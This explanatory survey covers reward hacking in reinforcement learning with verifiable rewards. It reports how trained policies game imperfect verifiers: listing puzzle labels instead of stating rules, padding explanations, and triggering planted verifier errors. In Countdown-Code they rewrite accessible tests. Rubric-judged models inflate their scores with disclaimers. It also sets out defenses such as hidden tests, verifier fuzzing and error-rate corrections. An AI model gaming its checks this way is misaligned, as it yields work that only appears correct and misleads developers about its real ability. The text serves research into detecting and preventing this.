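Verifiable rewards are still sometimes wrong, because people or other models wrote the answer keys and tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, contain errors. A wrong key is usually harder to exploit than a rater's preference for long answers, because the policy would have to produce one particular wrong answer to one problem, whereas padding an answer can raise the reward on almost any prompt.

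### What the verdict leaves out

Persuasive wording cannot get invalid code past a compiler, but a compiler checks much less than developers want. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) claims that verifiable rewards effectively eliminate the risk of reward hacking because a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker, though it later warns of solutions that pass verification and fail to generalize.

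Formal proofs have the same limitation. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean, a proof checker, certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone has translated the problem into the wrong statement, a valid proof can leave the original problem unsolved.

In mathematics, a correct final answer is a proxy for sound reasoning. The proxy works well when the answer is hard to guess, since few faulty derivations end in the right seven-digit number. It works much worse for multiple-choice questions, where a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

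Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, describe a response to a medical multiple-choice question that had the required structure but no reasoning. The prompt told the model to reason between two tags and then give its answer. For a patient with itchy, watery eyes, the model wrote a single sentence between the tags, naming the eye drops it considered most appropriate, and then chose the matching letter.

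To discourage this, Tarek and Beheshti subtract a penalty when the text between the tags resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". They measure the resemblance with a pretrained language model. This brings back into the reward a learned component, which can make mistakes on text unlike its training data.

In programming, passed tests are a proxy for correct software. A test suite for a sorting function might include only short lists of positive numbers. A program that fails on negative numbers or takes hours to sort a long list would still earn full reward. The tests also don't measure whether the code is secure or readable to other programmers unless someone has written checks for that.

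The reward also does not measure abilities outside the training task. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, verifiable rewards improved performance on the targeted benchmarks, but policies that moved further from the initial model usually had lower average scores across all evaluations. An arithmetic verifier does not penalize a policy for getting worse at other tasks, so a KL penalty can still be useful when the verifier is accurate.

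### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a response that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task. A false negative is a response that the verifier rejects although it succeeds. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, define a rate for each. In the notation that Gupta and Joshi use,

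$$\rho^+ = P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad \rho^- = P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{correct})$$

Both rates depend on what counts as correct. A lucky guess is a true positive if the developers care only about the final answer, but a false positive if they also want valid reasoning.

Neither rate shows how many of the rewarded responses are wrong. That share also depends on how often the policy is right. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, Bayes' rule gives

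$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\rho^+(1-p)}{\rho^+(1-p) + (1-\rho^-)\,p}$$

Suppose that a test suite accepts every correct program and 2 percent of wrong ones. For 10,000 submitted programs, the results are:

| Policy's success rate | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |
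| 1% | 100 | 198 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 95% |

Every row uses the same test suite. When the policy solves a problem half the time, nearly all the reward goes to correct programs, but when it succeeds less than about 2 percent of the time, most of the reward goes to incorrect ones.

GRPO makes false positives more harmful on hard problems, because its standardization gives extra weight to rare accepted responses. In a group of 16 responses, the size DeepSeek used, an accepted response gets a standardized value of 1 when the verifier accepts eight and 3.9 when it accepts only one. On a problem with a 0.1 percent success rate, a lone accepted response is probably a false positive.

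The false positive rate can change during training even though the rule does not. On the problem that the policy initially solves 10 percent of the time, wrong programs that pass make up another 1.8 percent of its output. Correct programs and wrong ones that pass earn the same reward, so under the closed-form solution their ratio stays the same while rejected programs become rare. If $\beta$ is small, the optimal policy writes about 85 percent correct programs and 15 percent wrong ones that pass. Nearly all its wrong programs are then false positives, so $\rho^+$ has risen from 2 percent to almost 100 percent.

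An error rate measured before training describes the initial policy's mistakes, so a developer has to measure it again on the trained policy's outputs. Cai and colleagues correct for verifier errors with formulas that assume the same error rates for all responses, but they acknowledge that real errors can depend on a response's content.

### How often verifiers err

Answer matchers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, at least 99 percent of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers recognized only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers on average. On general science questions, where a correct answer can take many more forms, they recognized only 35 to 58 percent.

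Another comparison used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4 percent and no false positives. A language model used as the checker had a false negative rate of 16.2 percent and a false positive rate of 33.6 percent.

In an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5 percent were correct. This frequently cited figure is easy to mistake for the false negative rate $\rho^-$, which is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects and so also depends on how many correct responses it accepts. If a checker accepts 800 of 1,000 responses, all of them correct, and 77 of the 200 it rejects are also correct, then $\rho^-$ is 77 out of 877, or 9 percent. If it accepts only 100, all of them correct, and 38.5 percent of the 900 it rejects are also correct, $\rho^-$ is 78 percent.

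An answer matcher's false negatives withhold reward from correct answers. This slows learning and favors whatever notation the matcher recognizes, but it usually doesn't teach the policy wrong answers.

Test suites more often err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 19 to 29 percent. For MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, the original tests accepted 15.3 percent of a base model's samples that a larger suite rejected, although only about half of these were wrong on inspection. The 2 percent in the example above may be optimistic for a small test suite.

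### Why a higher score may not come from the verifier

During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. To conclude that the model learned to solve the problems from the verifier's feedback, we would need to compare this gain with the gain from a reward that contains no information about correctness.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and, for comparison, with rewards based on the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 with rewards based on the correct answers. Almost three quarters of the gain therefore did not require a verifier that could identify the right answers. Other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen's gains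 also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such spurious rewards. A random reward is 1 with probability one half, whatever the response. An inverted reward gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to correct ones. The third gives 1 to responses that match an incorrect label obtained by majority vote among the model's own answers.

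The paper attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Training might then only make the model more likely to recall answers it had memorized. On a new dataset without this overlap, only correct rewards produced steady gains.

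*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the cause inside the models and finds signs of memorization in two Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo. For these tests, it counts a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterward. This criterion is weak because an answer can also become correct through chance or better formatting.

Shao and colleagues offered a different explanation, based on clipping. With random rewards, increases and decreases in a response's probability should cancel on average, but clipping upsets this balance. If the upper limit on the probability ratio is 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, while a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. Clipping therefore blocks more of the increases for rare tokens, and the policy drifts toward what it already does most often. They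 argue that for Qwen2.5-Math, this means reasoning in the style of program code.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. According to Gupta and Joshi, it finds that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. It argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, or how evenly the policy spreads probability over its options. Its training problems came from datasets that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math do not list among their sources. The model is therefore less likely to have already seen those problems, but it may still have seen the test problems.

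Gupta and Joshi regard the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. They recommend comparing a verifier with random and format-only rewards, on more than one model family and on benchmarks released after the models' training data was collected. Without such controls, a leaked benchmark can also hide reward hacking, because the score used in place of the true reward may rise while the policy gets no better at solving new problems.

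## How policies exploit program-based verifiers

Developers can measure before training how often a verifier accepts wrong responses. But researchers who tested in 2026 whether reinforcement learning then makes those responses more common got conflicting results.

### Listing cases instead of finding a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles about toy trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short general rule that explains the labels, such as "A train is eastbound if it carries a red car." The verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it gives every train the correct label.

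A response can pass this check without containing a general rule by copying the labels from the prompt, stating that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound and so on. Some responses listed the labels openly, and others put them in a formula that looked like a rule but named individual cars.

To detect such shortcuts, Helff and colleagues gave every train and car a new name, without changing colors or other properties, and ran the same answer on the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a statement about train 0 fails because no train has that name anymore. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the renamed one.

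Out of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano took 368 shortcuts, GPT-5 mini took more than 80 at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-5 took 4. Most of these shortcuts were on the harder puzzles. OLMo-3.1 32B, an open model, took 13. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, the chat version of GPT-5 and three Ministral models took none.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Their comparison between models only partly supports this, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts. GPT-5 mini also took none at low reasoning effort, although it solved only 8 percent of the hardest puzzles.

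Their training experiment is more direct evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and one with the renamed check. In the first run, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept climbing while the renamed score leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. They did only one run per verifier, but the two runs differed only in the reward.

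Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A response that described each eastbound train by its complete set of cars would still pass after the renaming, even though it would not be a general rule.

### Training on leaky test suites

Helff and colleagues' verifier had one flaw that a policy could exploit on every puzzle. Ordinary test suites for code have many small gaps, each in a different task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how such gaps affect training.

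Zhang used 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. One group of models earned reward for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 extra tests per task from MBPP+, a later extension. Training was otherwise the same, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model, GRPO without a KL penalty, 400 steps and five runs per test suite. Zhang then scored both groups on 292 other programming tasks, always with the extra tests.

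Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons before seeing any outcomes. The primary comparison tested whether training on the original tests would lower accuracy on the new tasks by less than 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy was 0.20 points lower, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. During training, the models trained on the original tests had collected 8.37 points more reward than the other group, so the leak inflated the reward without a measurable effect on ability.

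Zhang's second registered prediction was about which tasks would produce false positives. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the initial model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. On the tasks this audit flagged, 45.9 percent of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1 percent on the remaining tasks.

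The share of false positives among rewarded programs barely changed during training, rising from 14.5 percent in the first quarter to 15.2 percent in the last. Training could have made wrong programs more common, because in about 12 percent of the GRPO groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so the whole positive update went to wrong code. But the initial models already made the same mistakes. Of 11 recurring errors, 9 were at least as common among accepted wrong programs before training as after. Zhang concludes that training passed on existing errors and did not teach the models to exploit the tests.

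Two other small models showed the same pattern. Doubling their training to 800 steps did not raise false positives, though for one model the test was too weak to rule out a moderate increase.

The setting was mild. Both groups improved by only 1.6 to 2.9 points on the new tasks, so even a loss of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of the gain from training. Many of the false positives were harmless. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 from the main experiment and confirmed that 47.6 percent were wrong code. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test or a time limit.

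### Seven defective verifiers and an exact one

The extra tests are also sometimes wrong, so they cannot provide the true reward for every response. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true reward.

In this task, a language model has to explain why access rules allow or block a software agent's action. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and the model must name the ones responsible. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, which is few enough for a program to check every combination and list each smallest set of features that settles a given decision.

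The true reward combines precision $P$, the share of named features that matter, with recall $R$, the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation names:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Excessive length and stating the wrong decision also lower the score. If three features determine a decision, an explanation that names only those three receives a score of 1. An explanation that names those three and five others has a precision of 0.375 and receives a score of 0.55.

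Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against seven defective versions of this verifier, while the exact version scored every output. The model scored 0.731 before training. It reached 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs that used the exact verifier for the reward, an average of 0.871.

| Verifier that supplied the reward | Defect | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
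| Sufficiency | Accepts any set of features that settles the decision, however many it contains | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features in the explanation | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only whether the model states the right decision | 0.714 |
| Random noise, 5% | Misreads each feature as named or not named 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Random noise, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
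| Random noise, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Treats related features as interchangeable | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | A language model reads off the named features | 0.865 |

The policy exploited both the sufficiency and recall verifiers by padding its explanations. Under the sufficiency verifier, the number of features named in an explanation rose from five or six to between 7.5 and 8.6. In one run, the verifier's score on new cases ended at 0.940 while the true reward was 0.667. Compared with training on the exact verifier, training with the sufficiency defect lowered the true reward by about 0.22 points, and training with the recall defect lowered it by about 0.18.

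The outcome-only verifier failed differently. Nearly every response already stated the right decision, so the responses in a group usually all earned the same reward. GRPO learns from reward differences within a group, so the model received no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps.

Heavy random noise did about as much damage as padding. The noise applied to each feature separately, so a 15 percent error rate corrupted about 80 percent of the verdicts. But a developer would have noticed this failure because the noisy verifier's scores were low, whereas the training reward under the sufficiency verifier was close to 1.

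The last three defects in the table did little harm because they seldom changed which of two explanations scored higher. Arunkumar and colleagues measure this with the selection error, the probability that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. They can estimate it from prepared examples before training. It was 0.50 for the outcome-only verifier, the same as chance, but 0.21 for the sufficiency verifier and 0.03 for the verifier with coarse categories.

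They then related the loss of true reward to the selection error multiplied by the share of training steps with a usable signal. Per unit of this product, verifiers that overrated explanations caused 2.3 times as much loss as those that underrated them. An overrating verifier gives the policy something to optimize for, here longer lists, whereas an underrating one mainly wastes good responses.

The size of the damage did not replicate on a second implementation. There, the sufficiency defect lowered the true reward in all ten runs, but only by 0.017 to 0.096 points, and five preregistered attempts to explain the difference failed. The audit therefore helps rank verifiers by risk but cannot predict how much a given verifier will lower the true reward.

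Even the exact score barely penalizes padding when most features matter, because naming nearly all of them lowers precision only slightly. When the researchers tested the trained models on real access policies, the model that had learned to pad got the highest $F_1$ score, 0.779, compared with about 0.74 for those trained on the exact reward. The differences were within the margin of error.

### Random errors slow learning, and learnable ones can ruin it

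Researchers who consider RLVR tolerant of verifier errors rely largely on experiments with random errors, which do not depend on what a wrong or correct response contains. With false positive rate $\rho^+$ and false negative rate $\rho^-$, the gap between a verifier's acceptance rates for correct and wrong responses is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, correct responses receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so $J = 0.7$. The average update still favors correct responses, but at 70 percent of its original strength. When $J = 0$, the reward carries no information, and when $J < 0$, it favors wrong responses.

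Some experiments fit this account well. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with the reward inverted on 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent without the errors. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were inverted, even though $J$ is still 0.4 at that rate. The pattern of the noise also matters. In another study, flipping the verdicts of whole groups at rates up to 15 percent lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping only 10 percent of individual verdicts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

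A verifier's systematic errors depend on some property of the response, which the policy can learn to produce. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a verifier for arithmetic tasks, in 2026 experiments summarized by Gupta and Joshi. When the word "python" triggered false positives, accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a clean verifier. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage was greater when the trigger raised the reward more and when the initial model produced the trigger more often.

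The policy can also alter the check if the environment allows it. Khalifa and colleagues built *Countdown-Code* (2026), a number puzzle in which the model writes a program and can access the tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, hacking took hold in two of six cases where earlier fine-tuning had primed the model for it, and in two of eight with reinforcement learning alone. At the peak, hacks made up 80 to 90 percent of responses. In a similar environment, Phi-4-mini ended with a hack rate of 99.9 percent and solved 1.2 percent of the problems.

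The distinction between random and systematic errors does not settle the disagreement, because Zhang's false positives were also systematic. The same wrong program passed the same weak tests every time, but such programs did not become more common.

### Why some systematic errors spread

The closed-form solution for the KL penalty predicts Zhang's result, since an accepted wrong answer cannot become more likely relative to a correct answer with the same reward. That solution treats each prompt separately, but in training, an update on one prompt changes parameters that the model uses for all the others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied how this sharing affects false positives.

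Suppose that the verifier accepts a certain wrong answer on a share $u$ of the prompts and that the policy passes the check with probability $V$ on every prompt. With a reward of 0 or 1, an accepted response scores $1-V$ above average and a rejected one $V$ below. If the policy writes the wrong answer equally often everywhere and all prompts influence each other equally, the average push on that answer is

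$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

At a pass rate of 50 percent, training makes a wrong answer more common if the verifier accepts it on 90 percent of prompts. If the verifier accepts it on only 25 percent, the answer becomes less common, because the prompts where it fails outweigh those where it passes. The acceptance rate an error needs in order to spread rises with the pass rate, so training can first amplify an error and later suppress it.

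Li and colleagues tested this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that learned single-digit multiplication. The task had 64 problems and 100 possible answers, few enough to compute every probability exactly. On each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer, so the verifier's false positive rate stayed constant.

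In the initial model, 12.8 percent of rewarded responses were false positives, averaged over problems. After training, this fell to 2.5 percent when every problem had its own wrong answer, and accuracy was 97.4 percent. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, it rose to 16.0 percent, and accuracy was 84.0 percent. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the results no longer depended on whether problems shared a wrong answer.

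The 16.0 percent is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2 to 56 percent, so it does not clearly show amplification. Amplification was clear with GRPO on sampled responses, where the share of false positives rose by 66 points when all problems shared the wrong answer and fell by 10 when none did. At the two highest learning rates, training amplified even errors that worked on only one problem. Sharing a wrong answer across problems consistently made false positives more common than they were without sharing, but whether they rose or fell from their initial level depended on the settings.

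The effect also depends on where the initial model tends to make the mistake. If it writes a wrong answer mostly on prompts where the verifier accepts it, training on the other prompts has little opportunity to make that answer less likely. When Li and colleagues used an initial model that made the mistake evenly across problems, training at the selected learning rate suppressed the error unless the verifier accepted it on every problem.

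The results suggest that the studies may conflict because some exploits work on only one task and others work on all of them. Each gap in Zhang's test suites belongs to one task, whereas changing the tests in *Countdown-Code* works on every task. Li and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis and have not tested it on the models in question. It does not fit perfectly, since Zhang's false positives persisted instead of declining. Helff and colleagues' lists and the padded explanations do fit, because both tricks work on every prompt. However, they are general strategies, whereas a shared error in the multiplication task is one identical string.

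A KL penalty counteracts both effects. When each problem had its own wrong answer, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 canceled the useful suppression and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. The penalty keeps the policy's mix of correct and wrong accepted answers close to the initial model's, which helps only if training would otherwise make that mix worse.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the verifier errs, the training algorithm can take it into account. Cai and colleagues derive two corrections for random errors. The backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

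$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, an accepted response gets a corrected reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct response, which the verifier accepts 80 percent of the time, then averages 1, and a wrong one averages 0. When the total error rate is high, the denominator is small and the corrected rewards become very noisy.

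The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, $\rho^-$. It multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by $\rho^-$ (0.2 in the example) if the verifier accepts the response and by $\rho^- - 1$ (−0.8) if the verifier rejects it. The average weight is zero for a correct response and −0.7 for a wrong one. Training therefore makes wrong responses less likely, and correct ones become more likely because the probabilities add up to 1.

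Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. With this estimate, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain rule-based verifier, across four models. Using the rechecks only to overturn rejections did worse than the plain verifier on three of the four models.

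It is not obvious why the corrections help. Let $G$ be the gradient of the response's log-probability and $r^*$ the true reward. The average of $G$ over the policy's responses is zero, so under random errors

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\, G] = J\, \mathbb{E}[r^* G] + \rho^+\, \mathbb{E}[G] = J\, \mathbb{E}[r^* G]$$

Even the uncorrected update therefore points in the right direction on average. GRPO's standardization removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards, so it would cancel the backward correction. Cai and colleagues avoid this by passing the corrected values directly to the update, so part of their gain may come from leaving out the standardization.

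Neither correction can stop a policy from exploiting false positives, because both formulas assign one value to every accepted response, correct or not, and another to every rejected one. Cai and colleagues tested errors that depended on the format of the answer. The forward correction reached an average of 31.9 percent, while uncorrected training ended at 17.6 percent, below the initial model's 20.3 percent. But the format changed only how often the verifier rejected correct answers, so the policy had no false positive that it could learn to trigger.

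### Repairing the verifier before training

Fuzzing is a software-testing method in which a program generates many altered inputs to find faults. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers. The fuzzer alters answers in ways that should affect the verdict, such as contradicting the final answer, and in ways that should not, such as changing its format. It then runs each altered answer through a simple verifier and a stricter one. Any answer that the simple verifier accepts and the stricter one rejects points to a possible exploit.

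Ray deliberately built faults into three verifiers. The mathematics verifier accepted 83 percent of wrong answers, mostly because it took the first number in the response as the answer. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23 percent, and a tighter numerical comparison reduced it to zero. For code, refusing to count printed text as a correct result reduced false positives from 55 to 26 percent, and hidden tests removed the rest. Hidden tests are cases not shown in the task description, so a program cannot pass them by storing the expected outputs.

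Ray wrote both the stricter verifiers and the alterations, so zero false positives shows only that none of the faults Ray anticipated remained. The study did not train a language model, but a simple search over prepared answers found an exploit in the faulty mathematics verifier within four attempts in every trial.

Real verifiers had fewer gaps. Math-verify, an open-source answer checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but was not marked as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 correct responses. However, it could parse only 76 percent of all responses, compared with 90 percent for math-verify, so it might reject correct answers in formats the test did not include.

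Better tests are harder to write for large programs. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found an incorrect change that passed the tests on 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. When a language model wrote additional tests to close the gaps, 61.9 percent of them rejected the known correct solution.

Developers can save effort by repairing the worst gaps first. Zhang found that repairing the tests of 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of all rewarded false positives. But the number of errors a repair removes is a poor predictor of accuracy. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that eliminated the same number of accepted wrong answers. One removed an error that worked on every problem, and the other removed errors specific to single problems. The first led to 98.7 percent accuracy and the second to 90.9 percent,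 and at a higher learning rate the gap was 38 points. The verifier's reward was above 97 percent in all of these runs, so developers could not have detected the difference from the reward alone.

A stronger language model can also review the accepted programs. In an exploratory test by Zhang, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs by the small trained models without running them. Given one correct program and one false positive, it rated the correct one higher about 89 percent of the time. For programs it wrote itself, the figure was 62 percent. A second model did no better on those same programs, so favoritism toward its own work is probably not the main reason. Mistakes by stronger models may be harder to spot, though Zhang tested only two such models.

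For instruction following, a stricter rule often cannot fix the problem. When the *Tulu 3* policy satisfied its constraint checks with meaningless text, the counts were correct, so counting more carefully would not have helped. A response that meets the constraint but ignores the question also passes the check on every prompt with that constraint, and shared parameters tend to amplify this kind of error. A developer could grant the reward only if the response also answers the question, but no simple program can decide that, so the check would depend on a model judge.

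## Rubrics and model judges for tasks that no program can check

Some prompts can have many good answers, such as a patient's question about a treatment or a request for a short story or an explanation of a scientific finding. No answer key covers them all, and no program can decide whether a response is accurate, complete and clear. To extend reinforcement learning to such tasks, developers write a rubric for each prompt and have a model judge apply it. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model drafts the rubric from the question and a reference answer, sorting the criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfalls (common mistakes).

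A rubric breaks a vague question about overall quality into narrower ones, and developers can see which criteria a response met. But the score is still a proxy reward, and it can be wrong if the judge misapplies a criterion or the rubric leaves something out.

### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion $k$ a weight $w_k$, which is positive for desirable properties and negative for undesirable ones. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion describes the response and 0 if not. The reward is

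$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A response earns points for each desirable property it has and each undesirable one it avoids, and the result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn. Response A gives two correct pieces of advice. Response B includes every desirable item on the list but also gives the bad advice to spread butter on the burn before covering it.

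| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | yes | yes |
| Says to cover it with a clean, non-stick dressing | 3 | no | yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 4 | yes | yes |
| Recommends putting ice on the burn | −3 | no | no |
| Reward | | 12/15 = 0.80 | 15/15 = 1.00 |

The judge has made no mistake, yet training makes response B more likely. A criterion with a weight of −5 for recommending butter would reverse the order, giving A 0.85 and B 0.75, but whoever writes the rubric would have to anticipate that error. A general criterion against false statements would cover every error but would be much harder to apply, because the judge would have to determine which statements are true instead of looking for a listed item. Even an empty response earns 0.20 under the original rubric, since it doesn't recommend ice.

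### Separating the judge's errors from the rubric's

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to measure judge errors and rubric errors separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. One model judge supplied the reward during training. A panel of three stronger judges from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same responses with the same rubrics, but only for evaluation, so any gap between the two scores must come from the judges. To find errors in the rubrics, the researchers also asked the panel to compare responses without using the rubrics.

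The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The first three rows of the table compare each judge's verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on responses from the untrained policy. The last row gives the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges rejected. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it at the current checkpoint but did not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier.

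| | Weak judge, medicine | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medicine | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that agree with the panel | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Criteria wrongly denied | 6.8% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| New credits that the panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

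The error rates in the second and third rows are shares of all verdicts, so they understate the share of credits that are wrong. On the medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained policy a reward of about 0.25. If responses meet a quarter of the criteria, the weak judge correctly credits 18.2 percent of all criteria and wrongly credits 10.3 percent, so 36 percent of its credits are wrong. The figure for the strong judge is 18 percent. Both figures are close to the shares of rejected credits that the researchers measured early in medical training.

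With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising, but the panel's reward on medical prompts peaked at about 0.38 midway through training and ended at 0.36. The rise in rejected credits does not by itself prove that the policy exploited the judge faster, because once real improvements run out, rejected credits make up a larger share even if they appear at a constant pace. Either way, the later gains in training reward were largely false.

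Results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, showed a similar split. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher panel rewards than the smaller one, but under the weak judge their share of rejected medical credits also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

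The judges' mistakes fell into three groups. In 36 percent of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion, such as one of two required conditions. In 35 percent, it credited something that the response only implied or left unsupported. In 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

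Some of the remaining errors attributed to the strong judge may be the panel's. On separate responses graded by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as often as the panel members did, while GPT-4o-mini agreed somewhat less often. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training configuration only once.

The researchers propose a way to decide, without a panel, when to stop training. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less likely the same policy is to produce those responses without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end. This measure can help detect when the policy has stalled in learning the rubric, but not what the rubric omits.

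### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

The omissions mattered even with the strong judge. After medical training, the panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4 percent. They also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
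|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The distribution of points probably explains this. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6 percent of the criteria for including something to 42.5 percent, but slipped from 51.6 to 49.6 percent on the criteria for avoiding something. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, rose the most, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent.

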